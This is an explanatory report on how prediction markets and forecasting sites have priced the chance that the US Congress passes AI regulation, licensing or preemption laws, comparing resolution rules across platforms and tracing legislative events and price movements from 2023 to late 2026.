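# Forecasts of whether the US Congress will pass AI legislation

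## The forecasting platforms and what Congress has done on AI

Since 2023, users of forecasting sites and prediction markets have estimated the probability that the US Congress will pass a law on artificial intelligence. Some of their questions concern comprehensive AI legislation, a federal statute that sets general duties for companies that develop or deploy AI. Others concern licensing, under which a developer would need government permission before training or releasing a model, or preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Forecasters have mostly given all of these low odds, and most of the questions that have come due have resolved no. As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed no such law. It has passed a narrower law on deepfakes, and whether that counts depends on the question's wording.

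### How each platform produces a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so they can read the price as a probability. Manifold runs such markets in play money called mana (Ṁ). Any user can open a market, write its resolution criteria (the rules that decide whether it ends as yes, no or void) and, in most cases, declare the result. Users mostly trade against an automated market maker, which holds a pool of shares and sets the price by formula, so a market has a price even when almost nobody trades in it.

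Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket stake real money, and anyone who wants to buy at 20 cents needs someone willing to sell at that price. Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange. Polymarket settles its contracts in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Traders on both have more reason to be careful than traders on Manifold because they can lose money.

Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than buying or selling anything. They can revise their forecasts when they like, and they earn points for accuracy once the question resolves. The site's community prediction is a median of these forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative also pool individual forecasts and score the people who make them. Good Judgment Open grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting tournaments, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative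 is a public site run by the policy research organisation RAND. One weakness of pooling is that a forecaster who never updates can leave an old opinion in the pooled forecast.

### What a 20% price means, and what distorts it

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Congress passes a licensing law by a certain date trades at 20 cents. A buyer gains 80 cents if the law passes and loses 20 cents if it does not, so the buyer breaks even on average if the chance of passage is one in five. If the price were clearly too low or too high, someone could profit by trading against it, and that trading would move the price. A law priced at 20% can still pass, and no single outcome can show whether the price was right. If prices are well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often such events happen, about one in five events with that price will occur.

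This reading assumes that traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. Fees weaken that assumption a little. If a trade costs one cent per contract, a trader who thinks the true chance is 20.5% has no reason to buy at 20 cents. The resulting imprecision is small relative to a 20-cent price, but the same fee is half the price of a 2-cent contract.

Locked-up money matters more for AI laws because the deadlines are often years away. If the market prices a law at 8% with a deadline in two years, a trader who thinks the real chance is 4% can buy the No side for 92 cents and expect to get back 96 cents on average, a return of about 2% a year. In a savings account paying 4%, the 92 cents would grow to more than 99 cents with no risk. The trader therefore has little reason to bet, and the price stays at 8%. An exchange that pays interest on open positions removes part of this effect. Otherwise,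 a low price on a distant deadline is probably somewhat too high, and the difference between 4% and 8% may not mean much.

Thin trading can do far more damage, because one person can set the price when a market has very few traders or very little money. One example is Manifold's *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models*, a market on whether the US would adopt such a policy by 2028. Michael Chen proposed the idea for it, drawing on policy suggestions that Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy published in April 2023. The price stood at 82%, but only six people had traded, and the pool behind the market was apparently Ṁ100.

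In a simplified example, a pool that small starts with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, which corresponds to a price of 50%, and the formula keeps the product of the two numbers at 10,000. A trader who spends Ṁ113 on Yes leaves the pool with about 47 Yes shares and 213 No shares. The price is the number of No shares divided by the total, so it rises to 82%. Manifold was offering new users Ṁ1,000. We don't know that one trader did this, but a new user could have done it with about a ninth of that money.

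Metaculus forecasters took a very different view of a similar question. More than 100 of them gave a 25% chance that the United States would make safety checks for AI models mandatory before 20 January 2029. Around October 2025, Metaculus displayed this question beside a related one, sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025).

The gap is harder to justify because Manifold's rule is stricter. The Manifold question resolves to yes only if the US requires both safety testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and independent audits by qualified auditors. The Metaculus question requires only mandatory safety checks, which can come from a law, a regulation or an executive order. Almost anything that satisfied the Manifold rule would also satisfy the Metaculus rule, so the Manifold probability should be lower, but it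 was more than three times as high. The Manifold price is undated, and opinion may have changed between the two readings, but the 25% forecast deserves much more weight.

Even 25% overstates the chance that Congress will pass a law, since action by an agency or the president could also resolve the question as yes. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028, a power closer to licensing. Manifold traders also gave much lower odds for nearer deadlines, with related markets at 15% for US regulation of AI development by the end of 2025 and 2% for a US or Californian licensing rule before 2026.

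### What Congress and the White House have done

Many of the early questions stem from a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the government should license the most capable AI models. Other companies also wanted rules. Ryan Hagemann of IBM said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) that the "stakes are too high for Congress not to act at this moment". President Biden acted first, with an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

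By October 2024, several committees had approved bipartisan bills on issues such as labour and election deepfakes, but Congress had not passed any significant AI legislation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024). Its leaders were then considering a package for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Even this modest package, which included support for research and guidelines for the use of AI, did not pass.

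Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and much of the debate in Congress moved from whether to regulate AI to whether to stop states from regulating it.

Congress passed one AI-related law in this period. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them. It puts no general duties on AI developers. On 22 May, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium from the bill.

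Despite that lopsided vote, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt failed too. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a law preempting them. The White House published its framework for such a law in March 2026, but it still needed Congress to pass the law, because a president cannot override state laws by executive order.

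Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed bipartisan text on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with four other co-authors from both parties. For three years, the draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.

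The draft was a compromise in which Republicans would get preemption of state laws and Democrats would get federal duties for the largest developers. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. Safety groups thought the draft conceded too much. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but said the draft did too little to justify overriding the states. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan within a week, and that the party was split between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation of its own.

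Trump had signed another executive order days before the draft came out. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, so it did not fulfill forecasts of mandatory checks.

Pressure grew over the summer, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-author of the June draft, wanted to add AI containment language to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. He was also pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. In mid-September, a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess that would last until early November. "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act," they wrote, as quoted in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress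 stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026).

The prospects were poor even then. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited both a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. A few senators kept trying, but on 16 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone. Two weeks later, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), they doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the midterms. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure that could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

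Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). AI quickly became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates that the Senate was acting "too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan covering outside evaluation of AI systems and rules to hold companies accountable, and raised the idea of banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

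All of this concerns laws that Democrats hope to pass next year. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes the debate over guardrails as one for the next Congress, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), dated 4 December, describes the incoming majority as still arguing for action. News coverage up to that date reports no comprehensive AI law, licensing rule or preemption statute. The current Congress has about four weeks left, so it could still pass one.

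Bills stall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Most never get out of committee, and in the Senate opponents can block an ordinary bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. When a Congress ends, every pending bill dies, so the Obernolte-Trahan proposal and the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced in January unless they pass first. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would still need at least four Republican votes. Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

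## What each question counts as a yes

A question's title is a poor guide to what it measures. Polymarket's page for *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* describes the contract as a forecast of a "comprehensive AI safety bill", but under the page's rules, a law that barred AI from a single kind of task would count. A question's outcome can also mislead. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) resolved as no, but it was only about whether the site's own forecast on mandatory safety checks would rise within eleven days.

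Before looking at the price, a reader should check which kinds of act count, what the act must require, when the deadline is, and who decides the outcome.

### Four checks before the price

Most questions about Congress count only a statute. Others also count an executive order or an agency rule, and one counts a California law. These differences can greatly affect the price. An executive order is enough for a yes on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which resolves the same way as the Metaculus question it copies. In May 2026, the White House said it was studying an order to vet new models before release. An automated trader then switched from No to Yes because such an order would qualify, and noted that the price had already risen about 12 points on the news. The trader also cited the GUARD Act, a chatbot bill that had cleared a Senate committee.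 But the rules exclude requirements that apply to only one kind of product, as that bill's disclosures and age checks do, so the rise probably had little to do with Congress.

The second check, on what the act must require, usually takes the most care. A duty to report safety incidents is enough for some questions, while others require a ban or a limit. A question's list of exclusions is often more informative than its list of what counts.

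Under most rules, a bill must become law by the deadline, and the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill. If Congress passed an AI bill on 28 December 2026 and Trump signed it on 4 January, it would become law too late to count for Kalshi's current contract or Polymarket's. The forecaster Eric Neyman's Manifold market on preemption runs until 3 January 2027, and its question is whether a law will "pass by the end of this Congress", so traders could argue about whether the deadline applies to the day Congress passes the bill or the day the president signs it.

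The platforms also differ in who decides the outcome and how. Kalshi checks the records of the Library of Congress. Staff at Metaculus and RAND decide the outcomes of their own questions, and on Manifold the person who opened the market usually does. Polymarket uses UMA, a system in which an approved user proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and holders of UMA's token can vote on the answer if others dispute it. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, an entry in a catalogue of market rules, gave the Polymarket contract a B for clarity and marked its source as "uncommitted". The contract's rules allow either government records or a consensus of credible reporting.

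### General regulation

Kalshi's contract covers only products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency app, repeats the same rules. A bill must become law by 1 January 2027 and do at least one of four things: ban the making of such products, limit how developers train them, prohibit certain uses, or restrict their import or export. A law that stopped Americans from using foreign chatbots or barred exports of AI software to a named country would count, but a ban on all exports to that country would not.

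Polymarket's list is similar, but it applies to AI systems in general, leaves out trade, and adds any requirement for human oversight of an AI system. A clause requiring human control of one AI-enabled weapon would arguably meet that requirement, and Congress passes a defence bill almost every December that could include one. The rules also require a bill to be "signed into federal law", so it is unclear whether a bill enacted over a veto would count.

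The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* used a definition closer to what most people mean by regulating AI. For a yes, Congress had to enact, before 1 January 2026, a statute that named AI explicitly, targeted AI rather than technology in general, and created a binding requirement, such as a transparency standard, a prohibited use or an enforcement mechanism. Executive orders, agency rules under existing laws, research funding, study committees and definitions of AI alone would not have counted. RAND's team was to judge any other case by the "spirit" of the criteria. The question resolved no.

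The Metaculus question for 2026 resolves yes if a statute or executive order puts at least one new safety requirement on a private company or other private body that develops or deploys AI models. The requirement can be as light as incident reporting, but it must apply because of a model's general capability or its status as a general-purpose model. Rules for a particular use, audience or type of content do not count, and neither do rules on privacy, copyright or federal procurement.

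Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* closely resembles another question but does not count executive orders. It covers models whose hacking or biosecurity capabilities match or exceed those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. For a yes, the US must adopt a statute or final agency rule between 16 June and 31 December 2026 that sets mandatory requirements for such models.

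The rules also exclude export-control directives, and the Commerce Department had just issued one. According to the market's description, the department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic then withdrew both models for all customers. The order was a far more forceful intervention than a reporting duty, but it would not have counted as a yes on any of these questions because the department acted under existing powers.

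### Licensing

Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* sets a much higher bar. It copies a Metaculus question, prompted by Altman's testimony in May 2023, on whether developers would need a licence to train large models before 2026. The description compares this to a licence to drive a car or fly a plane. California counts because most leading AI companies have their headquarters there and because states already run many licensing schemes, so a yes would not have shown that Congress had acted.

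Matthew Barnett's Manifold market, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, counted a statute, an executive order or a binding agency decision before 1 January 2025 as a yes. The government had to define a large training run by a specific threshold, such as the amount of computation, and set a start date. It also had to restrict those runs, for example by requiring permits or penalising developers who ignored safety requirements. A commitment counted even if enforcement had not begun.

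Biden's executive order of October 2023 met part of this test by setting a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Developers above the threshold had to report to the government but did not need its permission. The market resolved no, which fits the view that a duty to report is not a restriction on training.

### Preemption

Neyman's Manifold market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, defines preemption broadly. The law must expressly override state AI rules, but it need not override all of them, and it can also contain federal regulation. Neyman wrote that even the clause in a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, which would block state laws against developers in limited circumstances, would be enough. A law that penalised states for regulating AI without forbidding it would also count. Neyman excludes implicit preemption, which happens whenever a state law contradicts a federal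 one. Executive orders do not count either, so Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not resolve the market.

A user called AdamK set a much stricter standard in Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*. A moratorium must block most forms of state AI regulation, including rules on liability and catastrophic risk, at some point before 2030. A funding condition also counts if it puts more than $10 billion at stake for a majority of states. Congress need not be involved. A court ruling that state AI regulation is broadly unconstitutional could count, and so could systematic withholding of federal money by the executive branch, though AdamK would wait for legal challenges to be resolved first.

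The funding test reflects a problem that arose in an earlier market, Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*. Its creator, a user called Bayesian, first said the market would end as yes if the 2025 budget bill passed with the ten-year moratorium in it, and as no if Congress removed the moratorium or the bill failed. This rule did not cover the version senators then wrote, which made the moratorium a condition on federal broadband money, so a state could still regulate AI if it was willing to lose the funds.

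On 16 June 2025, Bayesian said that a penalty would count as a ban if it was so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI, but not if it merely discouraged states from doing so. On 27 June, Bayesian added that a penalty of $500 million or less per state would mean no, while $40 billion per state was in the range that could mean yes after further investigation. If the outcome was too ambiguous, Bayesian would probably resolve the market to N/A, which cancels the bets.

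The upper figure was 80 times the lower one, and the actual bill could have fallen between them. Senators were disputing whether the text put at risk only $500 million in new broadband grants or the whole programme of about $42 billion, and Bayesian probably had those two amounts in mind. But both were national totals. Spread across 50 states, $42 billion is about $840 million each, which is not a clear no but is far below $40 billion. Manifold's software wrote the summaries of Bayesian's comments, so the words "per state" may be its mistake, but traders who relied on the summaries could not have known how the market would end if the bill passed.

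On 1 July, the day the Senate removed the moratorium, Bayesian reversed a resolution and closed the market while working out the details. Under the original rule, the answer was now clearly no. AdamK intended the later market to count the final version of the 2025 proposal as a yes, so the same provision could have produced opposite results in the two markets.

### Three acts put through the rules

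The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not count as a yes for Kalshi's 2025 contract. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, a brokerage's listing of that contract, explains that the Act covers only the publication of fake intimate images, not the creation, training, use or export of language models. A ban on making such images with a language model would have counted. RAND mentioned the Act in the background to its question as an example of a bill that does not directly regulate AI systems.

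The Act seems to fit two answers in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, one on deepfakes of real people and one on pornographic deepfakes. Both still traded at 43% in October 2025, five months after Trump signed it. Under the market's rules, an answer that was already listed when Congress passed the Act should resolve to yes, and one added later should resolve to N/A. Neither outcome justifies a price of 43%, so that price is not a usable estimate of the chance of a deepfake law.

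The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came closer to settling the Metaculus question for 2026. The question counts executive orders issued that year, but this order's reviews of new models are voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on these reviews authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Metaculus question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, was still open in July, with 820 forecasters and a probability of 21%.

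According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier. Even a mandatory order might have caused a dispute. The June order lets the National Security Agency decide which models are covered based on their cyber capabilities, while the Metaculus rules refer to a model's general capability.

Trump's actions on 29 September were further from counting as a yes. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that six companies signed a one-page safety accord that Trump called "morally binding". The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The accord is neither a statute nor an executive order, and the order on terminology does not impose safety requirements on companies.

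Suppose that on 18 December 2026, Trump signs a statute that requires developers of frontier models to report safety incidents, fines those that don't, and blocks state laws on AI development for three years. The Obernolte-Trahan draft has a similar structure but also requires audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal research group LawAI, argues that any new moratorium would probably have to come with substantive federal AI policy.

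The table applies each set of rules to the content of the three acts and ignores deadlines, since some of the questions have closed.

| Question | TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2026 order | Hypothetical statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, AI regulation | No | No | No |
| Polymarket, AI safety bill | Probably no | No | No |
| RAND, substantive regulation | No | No | Yes |
| Metaculus, safety statute or order | No | No | Probably yes |
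| Manifold, Mythos+ models | No | No | Possibly |
| Metaculus, US or California licence | No | No | No |
| Manifold, large training runs (Barnett) | No | No | No |
| Manifold, any express preemption (Neyman) | No | No | Yes |
| Manifold, near-total moratorium (AdamK) | No | No | Probably no |
| Manifold, deepfake answers | Yes or N/A | No | No |

Both real-money markets would still resolve to no if the hypothetical statute passed, even though it would be the most important AI law Congress had ever passed. It would require developers to report incidents but would not limit what they could build, train or sell. If the statute also banned releasing a model before it passed an audit, the Polymarket market could resolve to yes, because its rules cover prohibitions on release.

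The Metaculus result would depend on how the statute defined the companies it covered. The Obernolte-Trahan draft uses yearly revenue. If that were the only test, a forecaster could object that the duty depended on a company's size rather than the capability of its models. AdamK's market would probably stay open because states could still regulate how people use AI.

### Why no single question measures comprehensive legislation

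None of these questions requires, for a yes, a federal statute that imposes general duties on AI developers or deployers. A law that only barred chatbots from talking to children could resolve the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts as yes. The president could make the Metaculus question for 2026 resolve as yes without Congress, and Neyman's market would resolve as yes if Congress exempted developers from state rules without adding federal ones. RAND's question came closest to requiring a general statute, but a ban on one use of AI would have been enough.

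Combining prices does not solve the problem, because one bill can settle several questions at once. Suppose the Metaculus question and Neyman's market were both at 20%. If either could resolve yes only through a deal like the hypothetical statute, the chance of that deal would be 20%. If the most likely ways to get a yes were an executive order on safety and a separate bill that only preempted state laws, the chance of the deal could be close to zero. A reader cannot tell from the two prices alone which case is right.

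## How the probabilities moved from 2023 to 2026

Most of the odds fell between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026. For several questions, approaching deadlines alone would account for at least half of the fall. Too few older prices survive to show whether the 2023 hearings or the 2024 election changed the forecasts. The latest readings, from July 2026, came before both the midterms and the September pressure on Congress.

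Old prices mostly come from saved copies of web pages, each of which shows a single price rather than a history. That price can be older than the date on the copy, since an archive may save a page that was already out of date. A market's total trading volume can only grow, so if two copies show different volumes, the one with less is older, even if its archive date is later.

### The 2023 hearings and the 2024 election

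The licensing question on Metaculus opened on 17 May 2023, the day after the Altman hearing that prompted it, so there is no earlier forecast to compare. A copy of the question from March 2025 shows 43 forecasters giving a 10% chance that the US or California would require licences before 2026, with the middle half of forecasts between 5% and 15%. Because that forecast dates from almost two years after the hearing, it is little evidence of how people reacted to it.

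The surviving prices for Kalshi's contract on AI regulation becoming law by the end of 2025 all come from that year, so they can't show how the election changed the odds, even though the contract opened on 1 May 2024, six months before the vote. A copy of Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* from May 2025 shows $65,897 in trading and a price of 45 cents on the order form. That was the price to buy at that moment, which can be far above the price of recent trades when there are few sellers. Some sellers may also have been wary because Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that month, and traders could have disagreed about whether it counted.

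By late November 2025, a year after the election, the contract was at 6%, according to the investment-data site Quiver Quantitative. On 17 December, Robinhood listed it at 1 cent. These prices reflect how little time was left before the contract expired.

Metaculus also asked whether, if Trump won, developers of the largest models would still have to report to the government at the end of 2025 (*If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025). A forecast of this kind should barely move when Trump wins, because forecasters have already assumed that he will. A reader would need a matching forecast for a Democratic victory to see what difference they expected the election to make.

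In early November 2025, a year after the election, the main version of the question stood at 5% with 43 forecasters, while a one-day version that accepted forecasts from bots stood at 15% with 106. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, a play-money copy, was at 12% with 18 traders. Trump had revoked the order behind these reporting requirements more than nine months earlier, so even 5% looks high.

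### The 2025 moratorium

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws drew far more trading on Manifold than most AI questions. Sixty-one people traded Ṁ120,000 on *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, and much of their argument was about Senate procedure.

House Republicans had put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that opponents cannot filibuster, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Byrd rule limits "extraneous" provisions in such bills, broadly those that have little to do with the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on which provisions are extraneous, and a provision that breaks the rule needs 60 votes to stay in.

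One trader, who had bought Ṁ400 of No, thought the Yes side had underestimated this obstacle. A ban on state AI laws looked like regulation rather than budgeting. If the parliamentarian objected, Republicans would have to overrule her, which the trader thought would effectively end the filibuster. Another trader replied that Republicans were more likely to win over enough Democrats, though that was unlikely too.

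Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, then made the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband money. Tying the moratorium to spending weakened the procedural objection. But this market's rules referred to the House provision, so the change left it with the same problem as Bayesian's. A trader who had sold Ṁ1,646 of Yes asked whether the current version would count. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), which opened on 6 June, avoided this problem. Its rules counted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal funding, and required only that the Senate pass it.

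The moratorium was still in the bill on 1 July, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so the Byrd rule did not decide the outcome. The No side was right to doubt that the moratorium would pass, but anyone who relied only on the procedural argument had missed how little support it had among Republicans.

The saved copies of these questions all date from after the vote, so they don't show the odds on 30 June or how far traders had expected the result. Manifold's copy shows only that the question resolved to no. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened the day before the vote, and by September its 19 forecasters were at 0.1%, the lowest probability the site allows. The outcome was already known by then, because on 4 July Trump had signed the budget bill without the moratorium.

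Good Judgment Open's figure was 3% in a copy from March 2026, two months after the question closed. This is probably the last forecast before closing, not an estimate from June. It was not necessarily a mistake, because the Senate could have passed a second reconciliation bill later in 2025.

### From August 2025 to July 2026

On 18 August 2025, seven weeks after the vote, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a federal AI bill before 2026 at 5% and the chance of mandatory safety checks by January 2029 at 35%. By early November the two forecasts had fallen to 1% and 25%. The first question had 126 forecasters in both September and November, so its drop probably came from existing forecasters revising their numbers. The second went from 104 to 108 forecasters over the same period, and no single event clearly explains its ten-point fall.

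Preemption was back on the agenda that November, and some supporters hoped to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill. Neyman's Manifold market on whether any preemption law would pass by 3 January 2027 stood at 38% on 24 November. LawAI was more sceptical. It thought the defence-bill effort was unlikely to succeed and that there would most likely be no wider deal either, though it saw "a chance" of one. The market then had only six traders and Ṁ725 in volume, so its 38% is weak evidence against LawAI's view. By 24 March 2026 it had 13 traders and Ṁ2,300 in volume, and the price had fallen to 24%.

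Forecasts of a safety statute or executive order in 2026 moved differently, because the president could settle the question alone by signing an order. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, named after the blog Astral Codex Ten, was at 37% on 8 January, but only three people had traded, for a total of Ṁ31. A busier Manifold market with the same title had 34 traders by 9 May. It had risen from about 19% to 31% on news of a possible vetting order, and then fell to 26%. By July, after the June order had made the reviews voluntary, the Metaculus question on which both markets were based was at 21%.

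Prices on the real-money markets, which pay out only if a law is enacted, fell sharply in the spring. Kalshi's contract on AI regulation becoming law by the end of 2026 was at 32% in a Solflare copy from 15 March and at 17% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Traders had exchanged only $31 in the day before the June price, and about $7,100 since the contract opened, roughly a ninth of the 2025 contract's total by May 2025. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June, so the June price cannot include any reaction to the text.

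Polymarket's AI safety contract rose from about 17% on 18 April to 27% on 25 April, although nobody traded in the last 24 hours of that week. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, so its price can change when someone posts or withdraws an offer. By mid-May the contract had reached 30%. Orrery's *The market moved*, an automated summary saved on 18 May, recorded a fall of seven points in a day, to 23%, and gave a volume of $151.51. That volume must cover a short period, because Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, put the total since November at around $99,000. If it covers the day of the fall, less than $200 of trading accompanied the drop.

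Miller wrote on 30 May, when the price was 13%, that the odds were low because federal policy had focused on countering state laws and the White House's March framework contained no enforceable rules. Those are good reasons for a low price, but traders had known them for weeks, so they don't explain a ten-point fall in twelve days. A more plausible cause is that Trump cancelled a stricter executive order in late May. The order would not have counted, but cancelling it may have led traders to think he would not sign a safety bill either. With so little trading, the fall could also have come from one or two people changing their offers.

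### How much of the fall was elapsed time

A forecast with a deadline should fall gradually even when there is no news, because each month without a law leaves less time to pass one. We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that a law is equally likely to pass on any remaining day.

Polymarket's probability that a law would pass fell from 27% on 25 April to 13% on 30 May, more than the shorter time left would explain. The April price implied a 73% chance that no law would pass in the remaining 250 days. By 30 May, 215 days were left, or 86% of that time. If the daily chance of passage had stayed constant, the chance of no law would have been 0.73 to the power of 0.86, or about 76%, leaving about a 24% chance of a law. At that rate, the contract would not have reached 13% until about 11 September.

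The table applies the same calculation to the other pairs of readings.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Expected from time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, federal AI bill before 2026 | 5% (August 2025) | 1% (November 2025) | 2% |
| Metaculus, safety checks by January 2029 | 35% (August 2025) | 25% (November 2025) | 33% |
| Manifold, any express preemption (Neyman) | 38% (November 2025) | 24% (March 2026) | 29% |
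| Kalshi, AI regulation by the end of 2026 | 32% (March 2026) | 17% (June 2026) | 24% |
| Polymarket, AI safety bill by the end of 2026 | 27% (April 2026) | 13% (May 2026) | 24% |

The passage of time accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in Neyman's market and half of the fall on Kalshi. It accounts for little of the drop in the Metaculus forecast on safety checks, because that forecast still had more than three years left. The Metaculus forecast also had over 100 participants, so it is the best evidence in the table that people had become more pessimistic.

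The Polymarket result depends heavily on the starting date. The price was 17% on 18 April, and the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 14% by 30 May, almost exactly where it was. On that reading, the price rose for a few weeks and then returned to its earlier path, and traders were no more pessimistic at the end of May than in mid-April.

The assumption that passage is equally likely every day is also crude. Congress often finishes large bills in December and passes little during its summer recess, so the passing of a spring month should lower the probability less than the calculation implies. News or thin trading would then have to account for more of the spring declines.

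The same method makes forecasts with different deadlines easier to compare. In November 2025, the 25% forecast for mandatory safety checks covered about 38 months, equivalent to roughly 9% a year. The 1% forecast for a federal AI bill covered two months, equivalent to about 6% a year. These rates are similar, and the safety-check rate should be higher because that question also counts executive orders and agency rules. In August, the implied rates had been about 12% a year for safety checks and 13% for a bill.

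By contrast, the 21% forecast of July 2026 covered less than six months, which implies a rate of around 40% a year. Part of the difference comes from its looser rules, but an executive order had also become more realistic, since the White House had considered a mandatory one only weeks before. The 40% includes the chance of such an order, so it is not the yearly chance that Congress passes a law.

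### After September and the midterms

In September, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but that the process might not be quick. This should raise the odds for deadlines in 2027 and later but have little effect on contracts that end in 2026.

For the 2026 deadlines, the earlier probabilities are now far too high to use without adjustment. If only the date had changed, Metaculus's 21% in July would have fallen to between 3% and 4% by 5 December, and Kalshi's 17% in June to about 2%. These calculated figures may be slightly low, because the weeks after an election are one of the times when Congress passes large bills.

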